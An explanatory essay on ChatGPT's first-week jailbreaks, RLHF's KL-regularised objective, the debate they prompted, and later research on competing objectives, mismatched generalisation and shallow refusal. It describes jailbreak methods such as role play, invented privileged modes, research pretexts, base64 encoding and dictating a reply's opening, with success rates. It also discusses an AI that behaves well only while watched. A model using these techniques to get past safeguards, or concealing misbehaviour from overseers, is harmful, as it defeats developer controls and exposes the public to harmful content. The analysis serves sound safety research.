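# What Zack Witten's ChatGPT jailbreaks revealed about RLHF safety training

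## ChatGPT's safety training and the jailbreaks of its first week

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had trained it to decline harmful requests, but within a day users were using jailbreaks to get it to answer them anyway. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. On 1 December Zack Witten, who later worked at the AI company Anthropic, began a Twitter thread that collected the known jailbreaks.

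These prompts drew attention because they defeated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI had used to shape ChatGPT's behaviour. RLHF trains a model towards answers that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. If a change of wording could undo that training, perhaps it had altered only the surface of the model's behaviour. Or perhaps the jailbreaks showed only that determined people can misuse a tool. People began debating these interpretations that week and still disagree.

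### Training a model to refuse

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that continues text. OpenAI built it from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model assigns probabilities to the next word in passages from an enormous body of writing, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. A model that does this well learns a lot about the world and about how people write. It will continue a crime novel as readily as a safety leaflet, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone refuse some of them.

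According to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT (2022), human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI fine-tuned its model on these conversations, mixed with data from InstructGPT, an earlier model it had trained to follow written instructions. From these demonstrations, the model learns to write responses like those the trainers wrote as the assistant.

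OpenAI then took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives to it and had the trainers rank them. A separate reward model learned from the rankings to score any reply, with preferred replies scoring higher. In the reinforcement learning stage, the chatbot wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization adjusted the chatbot to write replies that scored higher. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

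The reward model used in that last stage only approximates what people prefer, so a chatbot trained to maximise its score without limit can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. InstructGPT's training therefore included a penalty that grew as the new model's probabilities moved away from those of the reference model, the model as it was before RLHF. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a study of why safety training fails, notes that the same objective also rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. OpenAI did not mention the penalty when it announced ChatGPT, but it wrote that ChatGPT used InstructGPT's methods with slight differences in data collection, so the penalty very probably applied to ChatGPT too. Training thus favoured the replies that trainers liked while keeping the model close to an earlier version with a much weaker tendency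 to refuse.

A refusal is one kind of reply the model can give, and it becomes probable in conversations that resemble those where trainers demonstrated it or ranked it first. No step in this sequence involves writing a rule that forbids a subject or deleting what the model has learned about it.

OpenAI added a second layer outside the chatbot, a safety classifier called the Moderation API, which warned about or blocked some kinds of unsafe content. The company expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. It also acknowledged that the chatbot would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and that it might claim not to know the answer to a question but answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. This second weakness looks more telling in hindsight, because OpenAI was describing the model's knowledge but the same was true of its refusals. The company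 invited users to report problems, with up to $500 in credits for contest winners. It said it particularly wanted harmful outputs from ordinary, non-adversarial use, but the examples that spread that week came from adversarial use.

### The first days

ChatGPT usually refused when asked directly. When Popular Science tried it for *OpenAI's new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes*, it mostly answered questions about public figures and political controversies with reminders that it had no personal beliefs. In *OpenAI's new chatbot can explain code and write sitcom scripts*, which The Verge had published by 1 December, James Vincent found that ChatGPT would explain why it could not help with making napalm or planning a murder. But he also reported that users could get such material by having it pretend to be a film character or write a script about how AI models should not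 respond.

The first of these workarounds appeared on the day of release. Sander Schulhoff's *Jailbreaking*, a page of an online guide to prompting, credits several early examples to the people who posted them on Twitter, where each post's number encodes the time of posting. Late on 30 November, Universal Time, Nick Moran posted an exchange in which Moran insisted that ChatGPT had a duty to answer. Miguel Piedrafita followed on 1 December with a scene in which two actors discuss a robbery. Later that day Alice Maz, who wrote of having seen "a few people jailbreaking" the safeguards, posed as a superior GPT model. Derek Parfait and a user called samczsun posted their examples on 2 December.

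The word in Maz's post was still settling. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023)

 traces it to operating systems, where the equivalent exploit gains a user privileges that the system withholds. Simon Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, a blog post of 4 December, distinguished it from prompt injection, an attack on software that glues trusted instructions and a stranger's text into one prompt. A jailbreak needs no such software. It works on the trained model directly.

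Witten's thread began after Maz's post and before Parfait's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz then published a longer collection, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, and remarked that no one else seemed to have gathered the methods together. Witten had already started to do so, since Mowshowitz's collection includes Parfait's example, which was posted more than ten hours after Witten's thread began. Mowshowitz wrote that users had found several methods by the end of release day, and drew a sweeping conclusion about the futility of this kind of training. People also disputed whether the speed of these discoveries surprised OpenAI.

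### What Witten did

The strongest evidence of Witten's role is a citation by Wei and colleagues, whose bibliography lists a post by Witten as "Thread of known ChatGPT jailbreaks". The number in the post's link indicates that it was published at about 18:15 UTC on 1 December 2022. Wei and colleagues cite the post, along with Mowshowitz's collection, to show that jailbreaks drew attention online, but they do not connect it with any particular jailbreak method.

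Contemporary coverage does little to show who devised the jailbreaks in Witten's thread. Vincent names no source for the tricks. Schulhoff credits Moran, Piedrafita, Maz, Parfait and samczsun, but not Witten. Mowshowitz's collection names Maz, Parfait and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in its text, and other names appear only in screenshots. Witten may well have devised some of the methods, but none of these accounts establishes which, and the word "known" in the thread's title suggests that he was collecting them. "Witten's jailbreaks" is therefore best read as the jailbreaks he gathered.

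Witten later joined Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. According to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Zack Witten*, Witten began there by helping individual customers write prompts, and the work grew to include tools and teaching material, including a prompt generator. Witten also gave feedback on the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. In Anthropic's 2024 roundtable on prompt engineering, Witten recommended clear instructions and said that "talking to a model is very similar to talking to a person", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic experts share top tips for effective AI prompting*. BriefRead's *AI prompt engineering* reports that the roundtable touched on jailbreaking, but the summary does not attribute the remarks to speakers, so it does not establish Witten's view on why jailbreaks work.

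### Four ways round a refusal

In each type of jailbreak, the user kept the forbidden request and changed the text around it. This can work because ChatGPT relies almost entirely on the text of the conversation and cannot check who is typing or why.

Role play and fiction were the most common approach. The user asked for a scene, a script or a character's lines, and the harmful content became something a character would say. Schulhoff suggests that an acting scene implies no real harm can follow, so ChatGPT treats the request as safe, but this is a guess about the model's internals. The observable change was in the most natural continuation, since a refusal that fits after a stranger's direct question would interrupt a heist scene. Fiction did not always work. Mowshowitz recorded a failed attempt in which the user wanted information to make a novel accurate, whereas Willison recommended asking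 for ideas for a novel's evil characters. The failed attempt may not have worked because it still asked for facts and used the novel only as an excuse.

Other users told ChatGPT that it was in a special mode where its usual restrictions did not apply, or that they had the authority to lift those restrictions. Examples include Maz's superior model and samczsun's "kernel mode", named after the most privileged level of an operating system. No such modes existed, but the claims changed which rules appeared to be in force. A model that receives its instructions and its user's claims as one stream of text cannot reliably distinguish a real change of rules from an invented one.

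Claiming a research purpose exploited the training more directly. RLHF had pushed the model towards the reply that people would rate as most helpful, so the user described a situation in which the harmful reply was the helpful one, such as a safety team needing examples of bad output. Parfait took this furthest by asking the model for prompts that would get past a language model's safeguards. Mowshowitz's collection shows the templates it wrote and the replies to two of them, which gave instructions for hotwiring a car. Both replies also warned that hotwiring a car is illegal, which is some evidence that the model still associated the request with wrongdoing but no longer treated that as a reason to refuse.

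Other users changed the style, asking for the answer as a poem or in the cutesy baby talk of internet forums, and got content that a plain request would not have produced. Their requests looked less like the ones on which trainers had presumably demonstrated refusals, and did not rely on claiming a purpose or a rank. Full encodings belong to the same type, but the documented examples are later. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 post by Boaz Barak about addressing GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, in Morse code.

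The order of messages mattered too. Willison made a game of getting ChatGPT to suggest crimes, in which players had to start by asking directly. ChatGPT's refusal then stayed in the conversation as context, which made the model much harder to trick. But once ChatGPT had begun to play along, Willison could simply ask for worse crimes.

### The first patches

OpenAI seemed to respond quickly. Mowshowitz already noticed what looked like extra safeguards, and the number of people probing them was growing fast. On 5 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users, in a post reproduced in Gernsbacher's *ChatGPT In the News*.

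Around the same date, one user retested the circulating methods, mostly by asking how to hotwire a car. *Incident 420* in the AI Incident Database lists the test among eleven reports of bypassed filters. A short instruction to switch into an unsafe mode had worked on 4 December, but by the time the user wrote up the results, ChatGPT replied that it could not enter any mode but its default one. A longer prompt describing a different invented mode still worked. Poems, dialogue and code worked inconsistently, and telling the model to ignore its content filter worked only after repeated reminders.

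The test was small, and ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one failed attempt does not prove that OpenAI had blocked a method. The refusal in which ChatGPT denied having other modes looks like a fix aimed at one trick, but the test cannot show whether OpenAI trained the model further or changed the filter around it.

The same user also got ChatGPT to recite what appeared to be its hidden instructions. The text included the date, ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff and a note that web browsing was off, but listed no forbidden subjects. If the text was complete, the refusals came from training and the filter.

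Later versions of ChatGPT resisted the early prompts better. Schulhoff noted in February 2023 that older versions had been more susceptible, and Wei and colleagues report that developers updated their models against jailbreaks. But *classifying chatgpt exploits*, a survey dated 14 December 2022, observed that a user might repair a broken exploit by adding a technique from another category. By the end of that year, Reddit users were sharing a prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which combined an invented character with a long list of instructions about how that character must reply.

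## The argument over what the jailbreaks showed, 2022 to 2023

People drew very different lessons from OpenAI's patches and the new prompts users wrote to get around them. Much of the argument took place in the comments under Mowshowitz's collection on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

### What the training left in place

Mowshowitz concluded that if a model has an ability, someone will find a way to use it, and that no tuning of the model's outputs takes the ability away. The jailbreaks support the claim that abilities survive tuning, since ChatGPT could not have explained hotwiring if training had erased what it knew about cars. One reader wondered whether the instructions were real, because they seemed to come from someone who had only seen hotwiring in films. The claim that someone will always find a way is a prediction, and a few days of successes against one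 chatbot could not establish it. Mowshowitz's conclusion also doesn't rule out methods that act on the knowledge itself, which later work such as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explores.

Another reader asked what purpose the approach was futile for. Safety training might well stop ordinary users from getting harmful replies by accident and still fail against someone who spends an evening trying to get them.

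Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested why the abilities might survive. To predict much of the internet's text, a network has to learn something general and complicated that involves many of its parts. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numbers in small steps, builds this up gradually, and other parts of the network may come to depend on it. When developers then train the network not to use an ability, there are probably many simple patches that stop it in the situations covered by the training. Gradient descent may find these patches first because learning them is much easier than removing the ability. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could check this hypothesis, because nobody could see a network's inner workings in enough detail. A later commenter applied the idea to the jailbreaks, suggesting that the patch covers the usual way of asking and that a request for a poem about hotwiring a car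 happens to bypass it.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, agreed that patches are probably easier to learn but was still puzzled, because people who learn to avoid certain subjects can still think about them too. Dai supposed that people develop something like an internal classifier, which checks what they are about to say and holds back whatever looks forbidden. If so, it is not surprising that ChatGPT keeps its abilities, but this doesn't explain why its patches work so much less reliably than a discreet person's.

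Dai's tentative answer was that developers have more data for training abilities than for training censorship. They can train abilities on almost anything people have written, but someone has to label the examples of what to censor, and networks need many more examples than people do. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, gave a sense of the difference in scale. WebGPT learned from about 20,000 human comparisons between answers, while GPT-3's pretraining covered about 300 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The difference is enormous, although comparisons and tokens are not equivalent units.

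Another commenter rejected the premise, arguing that people are bad at keeping secrets and that nobody faces attempts as rapid and aggressive as those users made on ChatGPT. I find this hard to dismiss, because an attacker who failed could try again in a new conversation, where the model had no memory of the first attempt, whereas a discreet person would have become suspicious.

We therefore cannot tell from the jailbreaks alone whether the patches were unusually weak or the pressure on them was unusually strong. Researchers had to vary the requests and the training deliberately to separate these explanations, and they began to do so in 2023.

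Calling RLHF superficial also suggests that something truer lies underneath. The blogger Scott Alexander described ChatGPT as an alien that has been beaten into a vaguely human shape and shows through at the slightest scratch. *Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT*, another LessWrong post, disagrees. It argues that a language model can produce every kind of text it learned from, kind or hateful, and that each persona is one "projection" of that whole. RLHF made the careful assistant a large and stable projection. A jailbreak moves the model to a different one that is no more genuine, so a malicious persona is not evidence of what the model is really like. But the post also argues that RLHF can never fully prevent access to the other projections, so it agrees with Mowshowitz on the practical question.

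### Whether OpenAI was surprised

Yudkowsky said that OpenAI probably thought it was trying hard at precautions but had nobody on its team who was really creative about breaking things. That would be worrying in a company that hoped to build far more powerful systems.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped to develop RLHF, answered that this showed "a really poor understanding of what's going on". He argued that the attacks were not hard to find, that OpenAI had warned of such replies in its announcement, and that its researchers understood these failures before the release. Christiano was partly guessing, and he was not defending the safety training. He thought OpenAI lacked a working strategy, not people who could imagine attacks.

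Christiano still thought it reasonable to release ChatGPT with weak protections. Users could easily find the same information with Google, and a bad reply would embarrass OpenAI less if users had to go out of their way to get it. A public failure would also make the problem more attractive to researchers. He considered ChatGPT's confident falsehoods a much bigger problem than the jailbreaks.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone at OpenAI had written down a forecast precise enough to be proved wrong. People who know an outcome easily convince themselves that they expected it, so he asked the company to record its predictions before a release, in enough detail to show that it would have been pleasantly surprised by far fewer successful attacks. OpenAI could also publish hashes of its four best attacks. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text that does not reveal the text itself. Once the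 author publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the author already had the text when the hash was published.

Yudkowsky's impression came partly from ChatGPT denying abilities it had. He assumed that OpenAI's trainers had taught it these denials and thought them mostly true. Christiano saw almost no chance of that, and suggested that the model was generalising from a few human demonstrations, such as a statement that it could not browse the internet. Yudkowsky then accepted that the trainers had probably not taught the replies in detail. Jan Leike, the head of OpenAI's alignment team, later gave a similar account in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). He said that nobody had explicitly put in ChatGPT's stock phrase about being a language model trained by OpenAI, but that raters ranked it highly.

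Both sides also found support in a study that Anthropic had published a few months before ChatGPT's release. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowd workers to do red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. The workers tried to make a chatbot behave badly, usually in conversations of one to four turns. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. They did not know whether they were talking to a model trained with RLHF or to one of three other kinds.

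Across 38,961 attacks, the RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, while the other kinds showed no such trend. At every size, the hardest models to break generated 16 replies and offered only the two that a preference model scored as least harmful, though they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. RLHF clearly had some effect, at least against attackers of this kind.

One LessWrong commenter had browsed the attacks on Anthropic's best RLHF model and found even the most successful ones boring next to what users had got out of ChatGPT. The commenter reasoned that unless Anthropic was much better than OpenAI at training harmless assistants, the crowd workers must have missed a lot. The study supports this, reporting that Anthropic's staff had found attacks absent from the data, including requests to play a malevolent character. The commenter took this as a sign that internal testing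 could not easily match public release. Someone replied that the same passage showed finding attacks was easy and building a robust model was the hard part, since Anthropic's staff had found the role-play attack informally and without the public's help.

The reply is right that a laboratory could have known that role play worked, but the study is a poor guide to how many other attacks a laboratory would find. The crowd workers made only 3,081 attempts on the largest RLHF model, and about 50 workers produced some 80% of all the attacks in the study. Far more people tried ChatGPT in its first week.

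OpenAI staff gave their account to Heaven in March 2023. Leike said that everybody at the company had tried to break ChatGPT before its release, as had outside groups, and that OpenAI had known jailbreaking was possible. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, said the jailbreaks were not very surprising, given the convoluted methods they required. These are recollections from three months later, the kind of evidence Yudkowsky had said he would distrust. Together with the warning on release day, they make it very likely that OpenAI expected some jailbreaks. Without a forecast from before the release, outsiders cannot tell whether it expected so many so soon.

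### Alexander's case against RLHF

In an essay that December, Alexander focused more on OpenAI's failure than on what it had foreseen. OpenAI wanted a chatbot that journalists could not trick into offensive statements and used the best techniques its researchers knew, but users got such statements anyway. He argued that, whatever one thinks of offensive chatbots, it is bad if the world's leading AI companies cannot control their AIs. His examples included a hotwiring request in base64, which encodes data as ordinary characters, so users were encoding requests in 2022, before Barak's post about Morse code.

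The argument depends on how hard OpenAI had tried, and Alexander credited the company with a remarkable amount of effort. But the people who built ChatGPT told Heaven that, apart from some additional red teaming, they had prepared for its release much as they had for earlier models. Co-founder John Schulman said their biggest concern was factual accuracy. The jailbreaks are therefore weaker evidence than Alexander supposed about what a company can control when it makes control its priority.

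Alexander had three objections to RLHF. First, it does not work very well, because a model generalises only so far from the examples its developers correct it on. Second, even when it works, the results can be bad. Raters want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, and when these aims conflict, punishing one fault can encourage another. ChatGPT made up an answer when it did not know one, and answered falsely when asked whether men are taller than women on average, because the true answer might have offended. Third, a sufficiently clever AI could behave well while its developers were watching and do bad things later.

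Alexander supported the first objection with an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He wrote that Redwood had to find and punish 6,000 incorrect responses to halve the number of incorrect responses per unit of time, and guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again without ever reaching zero. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the experiment, supports part of his account.

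Redwood's system had to add a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt in which no character was injured in the new sentence. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a separate classifier rejected those it scored as injurious. Redwood trained only the classifier against attacks, not the writing model, so Alexander was wrong to call the method RLHF. Contractors looked for injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, and Redwood added their attempts to the training data. They wrote 1,492 examples by hand and 4,904 with a tool that suggested word substitutions. The total of 6,396 is presumably the source of Alexander's figure, but Redwood's labellers judged only about 3,700 of these examples to be injurious. The training data also included 12,514 paraphrases written by GPT-3.

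The halving refers to how often attackers found failures. After the training, contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find one, up from 13. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. On ordinary story completions, however, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious ones both before and after the training. Alexander's phrase about responses per unit of time is fair if the time is an attacker's, but his later statement that Redwood halved its AI's failure rate is misleading. The test on ordinary completions could hardly have shown an improvement, because the original classifier already missed so few injurious ones, partly by also rejecting about a quarter of the harmless ones.

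The experiment still supports Alexander's general point, since people kept finding failures after thousands of corrections. It cannot show how many corrections a chatbot would need, because ChatGPT had to handle requests on any subject and learned to refuse through a different training method.

### Misuse or misalignment

A LessWrong post written after DAN had spread argued that jailbreaks are a way of misusing a model, not examples of misalignment. On this view, a misaligned model pursues something its operators did not intend, whereas a jailbroken model is steered by a user towards what that user wants. The post argued that we do not expect kitchenware to refuse uses its maker would dislike, and that people do not meet that standard either, since con artists and salespeople regularly get them to act against their values. It also speculated that OpenAI had added its safeguards mainly to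 keep embarrassing replies out of normal use, in which case the jailbreaks were very weak evidence about the company's competence.

Several replies attacked the comparisons. One argued that a chatbot should meet the standards of software, where attacks can be anonymous and thorough. A phone should not unlock for a doctored image just because the thief who stole it wants it to. Another reply proposed judging a model by how much effort it takes to make it misbehave. We call people violent if mild insults provoke them, even if they would be peaceful in ideal circumstances, and by the same standard a model that misbehaves after a little prompting is not aligned enough. A third pointed out that the model might be aligned with the user who wanted bomb instructions but misaligned with the company that had tried to make it refuse.

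This last reply is central to the dispute because a model has to be aligned with someone in particular. A successful jailbreak gives the user what they asked for against the developer's wishes. Whether it harms the public depends on the content. Hotwiring instructions that anyone can look up add little danger, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found it easy to get ChatGPT to write bigoted text and noted that some people mass-produce hate speech for fun and profit. Two people can therefore agree on what a jailbroken model did and still disagree about whether it was misaligned, if one is thinking of the user and the other of the developer.

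A developer's aims can also differ from the public's interests. One commenter distinguished what is good for humanity, what OpenAI tried to do and what it managed to do. The commenter saw an alignment failure where OpenAI fell short of its own aim, and the usual organisational stupidity where the aim itself was not what humanity needed. Christiano had a related worry that if companies used alignment methods to make extremely conservative and inoffensive systems, people frustrated by those systems might turn against alignment research as a whole. Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, shared this worry but opposed sharply separating the long-term problem from present uses.

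In early 2023, Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, berated and misled users who had not tried to provoke it, which neither Microsoft nor the users seemed to want. Even commenters who mostly accepted the misuse argument about jailbreaks thought Bing Chat's behaviour was closer to an alignment failure than the jailbreaks were.

Wei and colleagues later avoided the problem by defining jailbreaks in terms of the model's training. Their definition reflects the developer's view without assuming anything about the model's aims, and it fits the evidence best. A jailbreak can be both misuse by the user and a failure of the developer's training.

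The word people choose still affects how they respond. Christiano expected that if someone used AI to hack or to make a self-replicating worm, people would call it misuse and propose that companies monitor their customers. Monitoring might stop the next such customer, but it would not change the training.

### Good behaviour only while watched

Alexander's third objection concerned an AI that pretends to be good until its developers stop looking. The jailbreaks are poor evidence for this, because ChatGPT misbehaved in public, where OpenAI could collect the examples and train on them. A model with hidden aims would have reason to resist jailbreaks during tests and misbehave once nobody could correct it. Alexander thought ChatGPT was too dumb to form such a strategy.

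Another LessWrong comment observed that users were searching for weaknesses and that ChatGPT was not trying to jailbreak itself. A reply argued that a future AI agent with a lasting goal would have an incentive to get round any restriction in its way, and that if developers patched each case they noticed, they would favour agents that did it without being noticed.

The jailbreaks showed that good behaviour in the situations covered by training need not carry over to others. The same failure would occur in a model that behaved well only under observation, but it can also occur in a model with no hidden aims, as it probably did in ChatGPT. Finding a jailbreak should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a model is deceiving its developers.

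Christiano expected developers to eventually solve the problem of censoring particular topics. He thought it would be best if simple solutions failed, because researchers would then have to develop methods more likely to work against deliberate treachery by an AI. Hilton expected jailbreaking to be easier to fix, for practical purposes, than the model's tendency to make things up, and hoped that a fix would not lead people to conclude that much smarter models would be as easy to align.

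## Experiments on why refusal training failed

In July 2023, Wei and colleagues published what appears to be the first systematic explanation of the jailbreaks that Witten and others had collected. They proposed two ways safety training can fail, used each to design new jailbreaks, and tested these on the leading chatbots of the time.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for failures that occur when a user's prompt makes these usually compatible aims conflict. The model can then refuse only by writing something that the rest of its training made very improbable.

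The role-play jailbreaks of the first week fit this description, because an instruction to play a character is harmless in itself and a refusal would interrupt the scene. DAN also required a label at the start of each answer. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) includes claims of a research purpose in the same category.

The other failure, mismatched generalisation, occurs because a model learns many abilities in pretraining that its safety training doesn't cover. Large models learned to read base64, for example, but trainers probably never demonstrated a refusal to a harmful request written in it. The model can understand such a request and answer it like any other. Writing a request in Morse code or splitting a sensitive word into pieces works for the same reason.

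Changes of style can exploit either failure. Baby talk takes a request outside what the safety training covered. Wei and colleagues classify telling the model not to use long words as competing objectives, because the model learned to refuse in formal language, which is hard to do without long words.

### What the RLHF objective predicts

The mathematics of RLHF shows how both failures can arise. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives the reply $y$, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the same probability in the reference model, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

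$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's replies and equals zero only when the two models agree. $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence counts.

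This objective has an exact solution, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) sets out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, so the best the training can do is make the second part zero by matching $\pi^*$. The paper reads this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same solution for newer training in which an automatic check of correctness supplies the reward.

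Suppose, for example, that $\beta = 1$, that every reply to a harmful request either refuses or complies, and that the reward model scores refusal 5 points higher. Training then multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model refuses 10% of the time, its odds of refusal are 1 to 9, and the trained model refuses about 94% of the time.

Suppose competing objectives arise because the user wraps the request in a scene where a refusal would be so out of place that the reference model refuses only 0.1% of the time. Refusal still earns 5 more points of reward, but the trained model refuses only about 13% of the time. Mismatched generalisation occurs if the user instead encodes the request and the reward model, which was not trained on anything like it, scores both replies equally. Training then leaves the odds of refusal unchanged, and the model refuses 10% of the time.

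The two failures need different remedies. Halving $\beta$ or nearly doubling the reward gap would raise refusals in the role-play scene from 13% to about 96%. However, a smaller $\beta$ would also let the model drift further from natural text in all its other replies. Neither change helps with the encoded request, because there is no reward gap to amplify. Under the formula, RLHF also leaves abilities in place, in the precise sense that any reply the reference model could give keeps some probability, however small, as long as the rewards are finite.

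The example assumes that training reaches the exact optimum separately for every prompt, and that all refusals earn one score and all compliant replies another. Neither assumption holds in real training, which adjusts one network on a limited set of prompts, so its behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises. The example also leaves out InstructGPT's extra reward for predicting ordinary text. The percentages therefore illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates of ChatGPT's actual refusal rates.

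### Tests on the models of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods, including a control that simply asked, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023. They used 32 curated requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so the developers had already identified them as harmful. They then tried the three best methods on 317 more requests that GPT-4 had generated and that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at this second set until they had collected the results.

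They labelled the replies by hand, partly because many were encoded or garbled. They counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply was harmful and on topic, even if inaccurate, so the figures measure how often refusal failed, not how dangerous the replies were.

| Method | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Dictating the reply's opening words | 22% | 0% |
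| Banning the usual language of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 for both request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Best-performing role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination of methods | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

These are shares of the 32 curated requests. The strongest combination did about as well on the 317 held-out requests, succeeding on 93% of them for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude, so it is close to a universal jailbreak for both. The last row describes an attacker who can try every method, so it doesn't mean that any single method always worked.

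Some of the methods were deliberately weakened copies of others, and these comparisons are more useful for identifying causes than the main results are. GPT-4 answered seven of the 32 requests when the prompt dictated the opening of its reply and two when the researchers replaced that opening with a plain greeting, which is a small difference on so few requests. The evidence from the other comparison is stronger, since GPT-4 answered eight requests when the prompt banned the language of refusal and none when the prompt encouraged it. The wording mattered because it made refusal harder or easier, as the idea of competing objectives predicts.

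Unfamiliar input alone does not easily explain the base64 results. GPT-4 answered eleven requests when both request and reply were in base64, but only three when just the request was. Wei and colleagues infer that the readable beginning of a reply helps steer the model towards refusal, so encoding the reply removes some of that guidance.

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and pure role play never worked on it. A prompt that added a staged rant to the role play worked on 9% of the curated requests. But Claude also refused a harmless question about unicorns when it came inside the same role-play prompts, so it seems to have learned to reject the format more than the harm. Other methods still got it to answer every curated request.

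Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, so a larger model trained on the same objective has the same conflict. They suggested that developers might have to teach human values from pretraining onwards, which in the formula would mean a reference model that already tends to refuse. Mismatched generalisation would persist because a larger model gains abilities that safety training then has to cover.

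GPT-3.5 Turbo illustrates this second point. It answered 97% of the curated requests under the best role-play prompt, so it was hardly a safer model than GPT-4. But it answered only 3% when they were encoded in base64, because it mostly could not follow encoded instructions, even harmless ones. GPT-4 could follow them and answered 34%, so its greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack. For the same reason, the researchers argued that safeguards must be as capable as the model they protect, since a weaker safety classifier could not interpret what it was supposed to block.

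Two OpenAI models are weak evidence for a claim about scale, especially since they differed in training as well as ability. The researchers also could not see the developers' training data, and they acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. The figures all describe models from 2023, so they don't show how often the same prompts would succeed today. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* extends the idea by combining methods that a model resists individually, and reports that the results support mismatched generalisation. Combinations are an ambiguous test, though, because the strongest ones in 2023 mixed both kinds of failure.

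### Refusal in the first few words

Researchers with access to a model's internals could test more directly whether safety training is superficial. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) compared two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the versions their developers had trained to be safe.

The safety-trained versions nearly always began their refusals with the same few words. Llama opened with one of two stock phrases on 96% of 330 harmful instructions. The original Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 69% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A model trained only to predict text can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can achieve most of its visible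 effect by changing how replies begin.

To check whether developers' training had relied on this shortcut, the researchers fed both versions of each model the same harmful answers and measured how far their predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The safe version of Llama produced harmful content in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when given the first 40.

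Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to recover once it has begun a harmful reply. The example replies that people write don't start with bomb instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the chatbot itself writes, and once the chatbot reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening to recover from.

This gives some support to Yudkowsky's guess about simple patches, and it suggests why dictating the opening of a reply works. Qi and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply themselves. ChatGPT's users could not do that, but they could ask for a scene or a label that made the reply unlikely to start with a refusal. Qi and colleagues do not claim that shallowness explains every vulnerability.

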